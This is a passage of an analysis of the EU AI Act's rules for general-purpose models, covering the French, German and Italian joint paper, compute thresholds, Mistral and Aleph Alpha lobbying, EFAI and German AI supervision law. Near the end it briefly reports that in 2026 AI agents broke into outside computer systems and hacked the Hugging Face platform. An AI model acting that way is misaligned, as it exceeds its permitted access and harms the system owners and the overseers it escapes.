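The table compares the joint paper's demands with the law as adopted in 2024. In the paper, the governments did not mention open-source models or a computing threshold, or ask for special relief for small developers. The last three rows therefore compare the law with a general wish in the paper, with its lack of a position, or with what France wanted later.

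| Demand | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rules for the models themselves | Binding duties for all providers (Article 53), more for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Refused |
| No two-tier approach | An upper tier (Article 51) with a notification and designation procedure (Article 52) | Refused |
| Codes of conduct in place of rules | Codes of practice as a voluntary way to show compliance with the rules (Article 56) | Partly met |
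| Model cards based on industry practice | Documentation whose minimum contents the law lists (Article 53, Annexes XI and XII) | Partly met |
| No sanctions at first, and later only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros (Article 101), starting a year after the duties | Partly met |
| A distinction between models and general-purpose AI systems | Separate definitions (Article 3) | Met |
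| An easy way for companies to report breaches | A right for companies building on a model to complain to the AI Office (Article 89) | Met |
| Fewer administrative burdens, with no specific relief for small developers | Reporting under the codes that reflects a company's size (Article 56) | Partly met |
| Nothing on open source | Exemption from the two documentation duties (Article 53) and from appointing an EU representative (Article 54), unless the model has systemic risk | No demand |
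| Nothing on a threshold; France later found 10^25 too low | 10^25, which the Commission must update when necessary (Article 51) | France's request partly met |

The Act gives small developers less relief than it appears to. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for every model provider at the higher of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, so a start-up with 10 million euros in annual revenue could in principle be fined 15 million. For most other breaches of the Act, a small company's maximum fine is the lower of the two.

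The three governments were probably not responsible for the open-source exemption. In its November note, the Spanish presidency asked member states whether they "could accept" such an exemption, which is the wording a presidency uses for a concession to the other side.

The year without fines only partly resembles what the governments had asked for. They wanted an observation period after which legislators might create penalties. The final law contains the penalties from the start and only postpones them, so a developer could prepare for a known date.

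### Which models the threshold caught

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computation went into training well-known models. The table lists the models that its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts at or above 10^25 operations and that developers had announced by the ambassadors' vote. It also includes the first European model to reach that level, which was announced later.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated operations |
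|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI (US) | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI (US) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind (US/UK) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI (China) | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral (France) | 26 February 2024, after the vote | 1.1 × 10^25 |

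On 2 February 2024, the upper tier would have covered four or five models, none of them from the EU. The count is uncertain because Inflection-2 was exactly at the threshold, which the law requires a model to exceed. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models worldwide whose training had certainly used more than 10^23 operations, the figure the Commission later chose as its rule of thumb for the lower tier. The largest model with downloadable weights, Falcon-180B, had used 3.8 × 10^24, which was below the upper tier's threshold, so no openly released model would have lost the open-source exemption.

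Europe probably gained its first upper-tier model 24 days after the vote, with Mistral Large. Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and rates the estimate as low-precision. An error of 10 per cent would put the model in the lower tier. The figure for its successor, Mistral Large 2, is 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which leaves less room for doubt. In mid-2025, Mistral was the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, which had grown to 33 models.

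Under the Council's threshold of 10^26, computing power alone would have put nobody in the upper tier when the law entered into force. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* recorded no model above that figure in 2024, and among the 33 models of mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above it. The Council's text also had a second route, based on business users, which might have put a popular European model of modest size in the upper tier. In December, a developer like Mistral therefore lost a generous threshold but no longer faced a test that could count its commercial success against it.

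France's complaint about the threshold was reasonable as a forecast. Rahman and colleagues observed that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows quickly, and that thresholds may have to rise to single out the most advanced models. But the duty to update the threshold can also work against developers. The law lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to change it, and if better methods let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model, the threshold should be lowered.

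### Defeat or partial victory

In the joint paper, the three governments opposed both binding duties and tiers for models, but the final AI Act includes them, along with fines and a regulator that can demand access to a model.

The limited reach of the strictest duties is weak evidence that France, Germany and Italy won in practice through the joint paper. Those duties did reach only a handful of mostly American models, but negotiators had agreed on 24 October, more than three weeks before the paper, to concentrate them on the most powerful models, and the three governments used the paper to oppose this. Had they succeeded on that point, Mistral and OpenAI would have faced the same requirements. The argument that they won in practice also rests on providers being able to meet the duties through a code.

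The code is better evidence of the joint paper's influence. It entered the text with the Commission's compromise, one day after the paper, and Agence Europe described that compromise as an attempt to reconcile the Spanish tiers with the three governments' wishes. The audit rules changed in the same direction. The Spanish draft of 5 November had made audits routine for the most powerful models. Under the final law, providers test their own models, and the Commission can appoint independent experts when it sees a need. The timing suggests that the three governments' resistance helped bring this about, although 24 other governments and the Parliament also had to agree.

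These were real gains for developers, but they fall well short of self-regulation. The AI Office oversees the drafting of the code, and independent scientists and civil society can take part. If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead. A developer can refuse to sign the code, but it must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

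## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the interest in national AI companies

Many critics in 2023 believed that two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had talked their governments into the joint paper. A company can influence a government by meeting ministers, by hiring former officials who know how a ministry reaches decisions, or through the state's role as an investor or research partner. A minister can also conclude, unprompted, that the country needs its own supplier and should spare it costly rules. Records often show contacts but usually not their effect, so the best evidence of influence is timing and whether a government asked for something that mainly helped the company.

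### Mistral's access to the French government

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Two months later the company raised 105 million euros in a round led by the American fund Lightspeed. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also took a stake, so the French state owned a small part of Mistral five months before the joint paper.

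Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, joined Mistral as a co-founding adviser. France's ethics authority for public office had barred him for three years from lobbying ministers he had served with, but he could still speak in public. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticised the Parliament's version of the AI Act, and that autumn he warned that the law could kill Mistral.

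In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed both O and Mensch to a committee that advised her government on generative AI. Google and Meta researchers and academic economists also sat on it, so Mistral was one of several interests represented. But the appointment gave the company's head and its adviser official access to the government during the last months of the AI Act negotiations. Because the government invited him, O did not have to lobby for this access.

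O also had a financial stake in Mistral. Capital, a French business magazine, reported in December 2023 that his consultancy had paid about 176 euros for shares that Mistral's latest funding round valued at about 23 million euros. O said he had complied with the ethics authority's conditions. The shares gave him a motive to defend Mistral, but they are not evidence that ministers did what he wanted.

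Mensch posted Mistral's position on X on 16 November, two days before the press reported the joint paper. He supported product-safety law and argued that duties should depend on the risk of each use. Companies building medical tools, for example, would then demand reliable models from their suppliers, and he argued that this would push developers to make their models reliable without separate rules for models. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner and former French economy minister, said publicly that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest.

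Macron made the argument about dependence himself in Toulouse on 11 December, after the trilogue deal. He warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and pointed out that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models.

The timing somewhat supports the idea that Mistral changed France's position. In the first half of 2022, France chaired the Council and drafted the EU's first duties for general-purpose AI. Cédric O was digital minister for most of that period, and Mistral did not yet exist. Eighteen months later, under the same president and economy minister, France opposed any binding duties for models. But in between, ChatGPT had made large models commercially important, and the Parliament had dropped the condition that duties depend on a possible high-risk use. A government that believed in regulating uses rather than models could have accepted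 the 2022 text and rejected the 2023 one without hearing from any company.

### Aleph Alpha and the German economy ministry

Jonas Andrulis, who had worked at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha in 2019 with Samuel Weinbach. Its clearest documented tie to the economy ministry was OpenGPT-X, a research project in which institutes and companies developed European language models. The ministry contributed about 14 million euros to the project, and Aleph Alpha and the German AI Association were partners.

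On 6 November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than 500 million dollars in new funding. Habeck welcomed the news, telling reporters that Europe would not have won much if it had the best regulation but no European companies. The trilogue talks broke down four days later. At the Rome meeting on 30 October, Habeck had already called for regulating AI where it is applied, but he may well have known by then that the funding was coming. The order of events is therefore weak evidence of whether the funding influenced his position.

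Aleph Alpha's investors may have mattered more than its own contacts. They included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, so a minister who defended Aleph Alpha was also helping several of Germany's largest companies. German press reports later put the equity at only about 110 million euros, with much of the rest of the financing in research funding and orders.

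Euractiv reported during the negotiations that Aleph Alpha had very high-level connections in the German establishment. That claim concerns access, which is easier to establish than influence. Andrulis, like Mensch, argued for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Bitkom agreed, so the German government would probably have heard this argument from industry even without Aleph Alpha.

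### Studies of the lobbying

In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. But the count did not cover the national ministries that produced the joint paper, and the Commission went on to defend binding rules for models anyway.

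In *Trojan horses* (2024), the same group argued that European start-ups had teamed up with large American companies to weaken the law. The start-ups and the American companies did make similar arguments. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though it could be put to high-risk uses. But companies can reach the same position separately when a rule would cost all of them money.

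Mistral seems to have opposed the Spanish presidency's tiered draft because it expected to build models in the strictest tier itself, as it did within months. If it had only wanted an advantage over its American rivals, it should have welcomed the draft. On this reading, the governments were protecting what they hoped their companies would become.

Lobbying can also work by changing which problem officials think they are solving. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, mostly about policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and thirteen described direct advocacy. Agenda-setting may also have occurred in Paris and Berlin, where ministers came to discuss a safety law largely as a question of whether Europe would have AI companies. This kind of influence is difficult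 to prove because it doesn't require anyone to give officials a draft.

### What Italy had at stake

Italy had no comparable company in November 2023. iGenius, a Milan software company, announced an Italian language model with the public computing centre Cineca in January 2024, and Sapienza University in Rome released its Minerva models that spring. The software company Almawave and the telecoms operator Fastweb followed with their own models. In 2025 Almawave, Fastweb and iGenius, by then renamed Domyn, signed the EU's code of practice. These projects were too small or came too late to explain Italy's support for the joint paper.

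As a country of manufacturers and small businesses, Italy had more to gain as a user of AI than as a developer. Users wanted cheap models and a choice of suppliers, but they also needed documentation from developers. If the Italian government had considered only the interests of Italian companies, it could easily have sided with the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which wanted strict duties for the largest developers.

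Exor Ventures, part of the Agnelli family's holding company, took a minor private stake in Mistral in the June 2023 round. This was the one Italian financial link to the company, and there is no sign that it affected the Italian government.

Industrial cooperation is a more likely motive. When Adolfo Urso hosted his French and German colleagues in Rome, the three proposed a European consortium for foundation models in their statement. Italy had little chance of building a rival to OpenAI on its own, but it had Leonardo, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, and could hope for a part in a joint project. Supporting the other two on regulation was an easy way to remain a partner. This motive is inferred from Italy's situation, as no minister gave it as the reason.

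### Mistral and Aleph Alpha after the vote

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors approved the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would offer the new Mistral Large model to its cloud customers and invest 15 million euros, convertible into shares. Mistral did not publish the model's weights, although it had become known for its open models.

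Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said the talk of European champions seemed to have been a front for American technology companies. The Commission said it would look at the deal. Mistral replied that it remained independent and that the deal gave it a way to reach customers. The British competition authority concluded in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, which makes it hard to argue that the deal was a disguised takeover.

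The deal weakened the argument that sparing Mistral from regulation would make Europe less dependent on American firms. Even under lighter rules, a European developer would still have needed computing power and customers, and an American cloud company could supply both.

Aleph Alpha's history is more damaging to the case for protecting national champions. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps governments and businesses use AI models, including those of other developers. It made this change because it lacked the money to keep up with American developers, not because of the rules for frontier models, none of which applied yet. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in late 2025.

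In November 2025, Germany and France chose SAP and Mistral to develop AI for their administrations. The German government had previously backed Aleph Alpha, a German developer, but was now buying from France's Mistral. Aleph Alpha was also not among the eight companies at the centre of the Paris industry call in December 2026, of which only Mistral was known mainly for building large models. If Aleph Alpha was the main reason Germany resisted frontier rules, that reason had largely disappeared by the time Friedrich Merz became chancellor.

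Mistral was less hostile to the rules than its 2023 campaign would suggest. In early July 2025 Mensch signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering the duties for GPAI models as well as those for high-risk systems. About a week later Mistral said it would sign the code of practice for GPAI models. The two decisions are compatible, because a company may want a law postponed and still prefer the simplest way to comply if the postponement fails. Signing could also reassure banks and public authorities, which were among Mistral's target customers. Together, the decisions suggest that Mistral could accept duties it had once presented as a threat to its existence.

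In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral for a stake of about 11 per cent. The round raised 1.7 billion euros in total and valued Mistral at 11.7 billion. It came after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect, so the rules had evidently not made a European developer impossible to finance. A lighter law might have brought in more money sooner, but there is no way to observe that.

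### From lighter rules to public money

In 2023 the three governments mainly offered their AI companies protection from rules, but by late 2025 France and Germany were offering them contracts. According to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), a joint press release from the German digital ministry, the two governments intended to form a public-private partnership with Mistral and SAP. The companies would supply software for managing budgets and other administrative resources, automate work such as sorting invoices, and build AI agents for civil servants and citizens. They would also set up joint laboratories and train staff.

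A board chaired by French and German ministers was to steer the work. The parties planned to settle the financing in a binding agreement by mid-2026, with the first uses in public administration between 2026 and 2030. The press release was therefore only a declaration of intent. David Amiel, the French minister for state reform, justified the plan by saying that non-European companies designed, ran or controlled over 80 per cent of the digital tools "we rely on". Mensch said the value created by AI should remain "under European control".

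Public contracts provide the revenue that Aleph Alpha's failure as a model developer had shown to be lacking. They also give ministers a new reason to care what happens to the company. A government that runs its budget software on Mistral's models has a practical reason to worry if the Commission restricts one of them. As a customer, it has an equally practical reason to want the models tested, and the press release included a promise that the AI systems would be explainable and auditable.

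Germany has also paid for research by companies from other countries. In July 2026 SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, selected ten teams for a 125 million euro competition to build new AI laboratories. Three teams were German, two were French, one was Italian, and the rest came from Britain and Switzerland (SPRIND, 2026). Each could receive up to 26.5 million euros without giving up shares. Spending German public money this way makes far more sense as a means of having several European developers than of protecting a German one.

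Demand for lighter rules continued after the move to funding. In its joint conclusions of 17 July 2026, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) called for "innovation-friendly" rules and for European technological capacity in the same sentence. The stated purpose was to reduce dependence on non-European suppliers, the same argument ministers had made for Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023.

### EFAI, the joint research laboratory

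The largest joint project is EFAI, the European Future AI Initiative. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) described a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. EFAI resembles the consortium in the Rome statement three years earlier but includes four more countries.

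The project grew slowly and then quickly:

| Date | Name | States | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | European Frontier AI Initiative | France, Germany | Launch in early 2026 |
| July 2026 | European Frontier AI Initiative | France, Germany, with a third expected by the end of summer | Legal entities "in the very short term" |
| December 2026 | European Future AI Initiative | Seven | Operations in the second quarter of 2027 |

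In January, 30 leading researchers were backing the planned European AI lab and its launch was due in late March, according to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A month later, Bertuzzi reported from an internal document that the organisers had still not settled the lab's funding, location or leadership.

That document may also help explain the change of name from "Frontier" to "Future". It listed research bets on AI agents, AI for robots and other physical machines, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The emphasis at the launch was on new kinds of AI architecture. "Future" suits this programme better than "Frontier", which usually refers to the most capable current models, and it keeps the initials. This explanation is an inference, and the new name does not prove that the governments lowered their ambitions.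 Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* still described the aim as work on frontier models, with less reliance on American and Chinese providers.

Telecompaper put the initial funding at more than 1 billion euros. Private partners have promised 800 million of that over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The rest is probably the value of the public computing time. Paperjam's *IA* noted that each state's exact commitment was not yet fixed. Open Future (2026) had warned in June that figures for European AI investment often mix actual spending with future commitments and political pledges. EFAI's billion consists mostly of such commitments and pledges for now.

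The promised private money comes to about 160 million euros a year, and ASML alone put eight times as much into Mistral in a single round. *Frontier AI initiative*, a Centre for Future Generations commentary written before the launch, cited estimates that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could afford to train frontier models from 2027. It put the growth in development costs at 3.5 times a year. EFAI cannot win a spending contest, so it has good reason to look for methods that other laboratories have neglected.

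Computing time may be EFAI's greater asset. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reported 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. The site publishes AI-written articles without human review, so the number needs confirmation. If it is right, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 11,400 processors running day and night. If these were the standard AI chips of 2024, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year.

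Spending a tenth of this computing time on one model would exceed the threshold for the AI Act's upper tier. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but the exemption may not last once others use a model commercially. France, Germany and Italy could then be sponsoring a developer subject to the duties they opposed in 2023.

The founders have agreed that the laboratory will be a non-profit with public and private backers. The early plan also allowed it to turn successful research into separate companies. The Centre for Future Generations saw an advantage in the non-profit form, because it would reduce the pressure to release products quickly. It recommended a board with both technical and political members, strong protection against espionage, and decisions that do not require consensus. These were outside proposals, but the last one matters more now that seven governments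 are involved instead of two. If each can insist on work for its own researchers or computing centre, EFAI could end up dividing its money by country rather than by scientific promise.

### The December 2026 Paris industry call

The French presidency published a second document, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), on the day of the EFAI launch. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, presented the accompanying commitments by eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* described four of the joint projects, three of which included Mistral. The company would develop computing capacity with ASML, work on low-emission aircraft with Airbus, and build models for vehicle design and safety simulations with BMW and Siemens.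 The fourth project was for chip design centres.

The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to 150 billion euros a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. The estimate depends on the success of projects the presidency was promoting, so it is better read as a statement of ambition. Another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than 3 billion euros in total. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the conference that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. In 2023 ministers had mostly warned that such restrictions might come.

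In 2023 a rule that hurt Mistral was mainly a French concern. Because of these ties, such a rule in 2026 would also affect a Dutch shareholder and German manufacturers. The Netherlands, a partner in EFAI, could be the fourth state that France, Germany and Italy need for a veto in the Council. But Mistral's new partners are also its customers, and a carmaker that uses its models for safety simulations has good reason to want those models tested.

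## Germany: party bargaining under Scholz and Merz

In Germany, ministers from different parties usually have to agree on the country's position on an EU law. The lead ministry drafts the position. Disputes that officials can't settle go to the state secretaries, who rank just below the ministers, and then to the ministers. A chancellor can press for agreement but rarely imposes a decision, because the losing party could leave the coalition.

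If the coalition partners fail to agree, Germany abstains in EU votes, and it has done so often enough that people in Brussels call an abstention the "German vote". In February 2024, the same month it approved the AI Act, Germany abstained on the EU's supply chain directive because the liberal FDP refused to support it. The directive obliges large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers.

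In December 2022, Germany approved the Council's first position on the AI Act but added a written statement of its reservations. The Council position and the statement together formed the basis of Germany's later negotiating position, according to *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, the federal government's written answer to questions from the far-right AfD.

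### Three ministries in 2023

Under Olaf Scholz, the three ministries that mattered most for the AI Act were economy, digital affairs and justice. Robert Habeck of the Greens ran the first, and Volker Wissing and Marco Buschmann of the FDP ran the other two. Scholz's SPD held the chancellery and the labour and interior ministries but did not lead on the Act.

Wissing was the most visible of the three ministers, but his ministry's influence was disputed. On 13 December 2023, days after the trilogue deal, the Economy and Justice ministries reported on the negotiations to the Bundestag's digital committee. According to the minutes, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, said he agreed with Wissing's public position on the AI Act but saw no sign that it had entered the negotiations. Wissing replied that he had represented Germany in the G7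 and had personally proposed the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The joint paper drew on that G7 process, so Wissing probably did influence it.

The Economy Ministry had put its view in writing before the paper existed, in the answer to the AfD that it sent on 25 October. In that answer, the German government wrote that regulation should start "primarily" with the application, because risks only materialise there, and that duties for general-purpose AI should be predictable, proportionate and achievable. The possible risks it listed were errors, hate speech, disinformation, manipulation and discrimination, all of which concern what people do with a finished product. It did not mention cyberattacks or weapons. It also opposed requiring that independent researchers get technical access to generative AI.

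That letter went out five days before the economy ministers met in Rome and twelve days before Aleph Alpha announced its funding, so the core of the German argument predates both events. But "primarily" still left room for some binding rules on models, which the German government rejected altogether little more than three weeks later.

Buschmann's ministry cared most about surveillance. Its department head, Klaus Meyer-Cabri, told the committee that Germany had always wanted to ban live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, and had said so in a formal statement. Most governments in the Council opposed a strict ban, including the French, who worried about security at the coming Olympic Games.

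### Why Greens and Social Democrats backed the joint paper

Brandl asked the officials which ministry had written the joint paper. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in Habeck's ministry, traced it to the economy ministers' meeting in Rome and described the work afterwards as a joint process within the government. Meyer-Cabri added that the whole government had agreed on the text. The SPD and the Greens therefore shared responsibility for the paper with the FDP rather than merely tolerating it.

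One reason for their support is that Habeck's job was to look after industry. Brantner defended the government's line as help for small companies. She said those that build high-risk products on someone else's model could be liable for its faults and needed information from the developer. A Green minister could support model cards on those grounds without thinking of himself as a deregulator.

The coalition parties also had other priorities in the AI Act. Six of their members spoke when the committee discussed the deal. Five asked about biometric surveillance and only two about foundation models. All three parties wanted strict limits on facial recognition, and they could accept lighter duties for model developers without giving that up. This is an inference from the members' questions, but it explains better than party ideology why the government could be among the strictest in the Council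 on facial recognition and among the most lenient on foundation models.

Describing the joint paper to the committee, Brantner said the government had never wanted to keep models out of the law, but had wanted smaller developers to meet their duties mainly through codes. Her account fits the December deal better than it fits the paper, which would have let the largest developers regulate themselves too. She was more accurate in saying that the paper had influenced the codes in the final deal.

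She also said, without giving a reason, that the government was critical of the exemption for open-source models. This makes it even less likely that Germany was behind that exemption.

The Greens and the SPD voiced little open dissent in that meeting. Parsa Marvi of the SPD reminded Brantner that the three governments had at first wanted to keep foundation models out of the Act and asked how she judged the outcome. He doubted that computing power was the right measure, since models were getting smaller, and suggested looking at how much people used them. Tabea Rößner, the Green committee chair, welcomed the deal because it created legal certainty. Her colleague Tobias Bacherle thanked the ministries for averting some threatened blockades.

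By then the government had lost its main demand, so critics had less to object to. The main disagreement surfaced in January 2024, when Wissing wanted to reject the finished law and his partners did not. The coalition had agreed to ask for lighter rules, but had never agreed to block the Act without them.

The CDU/CSU, the largest opposition group, pushed in the same direction as the joint paper. In a 2023 Bundestag motion, it recalled asking the government in September 2022 to leave room for innovation in the Act, because German prosperity depended on companies that could compete in AI. CDU/CSU member Thomas Jarzombek told the December meeting that the deal was the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed biometric surveillance and buried foundation models in bureaucracy. Only the Left filed a motion calling for more regulation, asking for "sustainable and socially just" rules. The Bundestag's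 *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) records that the Left's motion came before the committee on 8 November, two days before the trilogue talks broke down.

### A separate ministry for digital affairs

Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the CDU/CSU won the early election of February 2025. It had campaigned for a separate digital ministry, and its coalition agreement with the SPD created one, the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation. The partners also promised to carry out the AI Act with little bureaucracy. Friedrich Merz gave the ministry to Karsten Wildberger, who had run the electronics retailer Ceconomy and had never held political office.

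| Ministry | Under Scholz, November 2023 | Under Merz, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Robert Habeck (Greens) | Katherina Reiche (CDU) |
| Digital affairs | Volker Wissing (FDP), with transport | Karsten Wildberger (CDU) |
| Justice | Marco Buschmann (FDP) | Stefanie Hubig (SPD) |
| Interior | Nancy Faeser (SPD) | Alexander Dobrindt (CSU) |
| Finance | Christian Lindner (FDP) | Lars Klingbeil (SPD) |

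All the ministers in the table changed, as did the balance between the parties. In 2023 the Greens and the FDP had to agree before Germany could present anything to Brussels. Under Merz, one CDU ministry writes the first draft, and the SPD can bargain over it through the Justice and Finance ministries. Having a single lead ministry makes it easier to reach a position quickly but does not reduce the SPD's power to refuse one.

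The titles of two drafts of the same German law suggest how the tone changed under Merz. Under Scholz, the Economy and Justice ministries drafted a law on market surveillance and "ensuring the conformity" of AI systems (BMWK and BMJ, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*). In September 2025 the new ministry presented a version that replaced the second half of the title with "innovation promotion" (BMDS, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, 2025). When Wildberger presented the cabinet's bill in February 2026, he promised "maximum openness to innovation" (Table.Media, *AI oversight in Germany*, 2026). Merz himself has argued for lighter EU rules in a speech in Hanover, and his government sent Brussels a list of amendments.

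### KI-MIG and the supervision of AI systems

The AI Act applies in Germany without a German law, but the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG) names the authorities that supervise the AI Act and gives them their powers. KI-MIG does not cover models, so it shows how the two coalition parties deal with high-risk uses but little about what they want for frontier developers.

| Date | Step |
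|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Germany misses the EU deadline for naming its authorities |
| 11 September 2025 | Draft from Wildberger's ministry |
| 10 February 2026 | Cabinet adopts the bill |
| 20 March 2026 | First debate in the Bundestag |
| 23 March 2026 | Ten experts testify before the digital committee |
| 11 June 2026 | Bundestag passes the law |
| July 2026 | Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, lets it pass |
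| 29 July 2026 | Law enters into force |

The government assigned AI supervision to existing agencies instead of creating a new one. The Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, supervises all AI systems that no other authority covers and handles complaints and contacts with the EU. It must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The financial regulator BaFin oversees AI in banking and insurance, and the product-safety authorities oversee AI in machines and medical devices. A new competence centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur lends expertise to the other authorities and is meant to keep their interpretations of the rules consistent.

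The cabinet draft included substantial powers. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, listed unannounced inspections, remote access to a company's systems and anonymous test purchases. The draft also helped developers by letting them test a high-risk system under real conditions if the authority does not reply to their request within 30 days.

Supervision of AI used by the police, border control and the courts was more contentious. Data protection authorities had asked for the role, but the government refused, arguing that they might each interpret the law differently and would compete for scarce AI specialists. It set up a three-person chamber instead. Under the final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the chamber takes instructions from nobody. But its members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur,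 which otherwise works under government ministries. The Left reasonably doubted that this arrangement was independent enough for the AI Act.

The Finance Ministry won special powers over cases involving tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a tax authority's AI system breaks the rules, it can act only with the ministry's consent. If the two don't agree within a set period, the ministry takes over the case. The law also rules out fines against public bodies.

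The Bundestag's digital committee changed the bill the day before the vote. Its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), contains each party's reasons. The CDU/CSU said that supervision and innovation did not conflict and praised the use of existing agencies. The SPD pointed to its gains in parliament: a first evaluation after 18 months, indicators to measure the Bundesnetzagentur's advice to companies, and twice-yearly committee sessions with researchers and civil society. These are useful checks on how the authorities work, but they don't change companies' obligations.

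The Greens, now in opposition, criticised the authorities as weak and underfunded and complained that the government had taken until March 2026 to bring the bill to parliament. They made 21 demands in a counter-motion, including an independent advisory board, a public register of AI in the federal administration and a ban on biometric identification in public places. The coalition and the AfD voted it down in committee. The Left wanted the government to oppose any delay or dilution of AI rules at EU level.

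The coalition passed the AI law late on 11 June, with the AfD, the Greens and the Left voting against it, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. The Left had abstained in committee the day before. Running costs are estimated at 15.9 million euros a year for the federal government and 33.1 million for the states. The AfD cited the combined total as proof of a bloated bureaucracy, with six federal and 16 state authorities involved.

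In their opinion on the bill, which the Bundestag printed, the states also complained that it did not meet the principle of "one authority, one product". *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that an attempt to send the law to the two chambers' mediation committee failed.

In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, Susanne Dehmel called the law good news because companies finally knew who was responsible for what. The association also feared that authorities in different states would judge identical systems differently. The government had raised the same risk of fragmentation as an objection to the data protection authorities. Some fragmentation was unavoidable because the constitution does not let a federal agency supervise how the states use AI in their own administrations.

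The law has been in force since 29 July 2026, but most of the high-risk duties it is meant to enforce will not apply until December 2027 or later. The chamber must submit its first annual report to the Bundestag by 31 March 2027. The government's first evaluation is due by the end of January 2028, by which time the authorities will have supervised the first of those duties for less than two months.

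### Axel Voss and the CDU in Brussels

Some of the clearest calls for stricter rules have come from Merz's own party. Axel Voss, the CDU member of the European Parliament who had objected to the joint paper in 2023, was the Parliament's lead negotiator on a separate proposal on liability for damage caused by AI. When the Commission planned to withdraw it in February 2025, he called this a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). His adviser Kai Zenner later argued against pausing the AI Act in an opinion piece with Sebastian Hallensleben, *Don't abandon our values*.

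In autumn 2026 Voss turned to frontier models. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and some running on OpenAI models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing POLITICO, reported Voss as saying that enforcement of the AI Act, which obliges developers to guard against losing control of their models, was "not on the level" he would like. He directed the criticism at the Commission and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, a fellow CDU politician, rather than at the German government.

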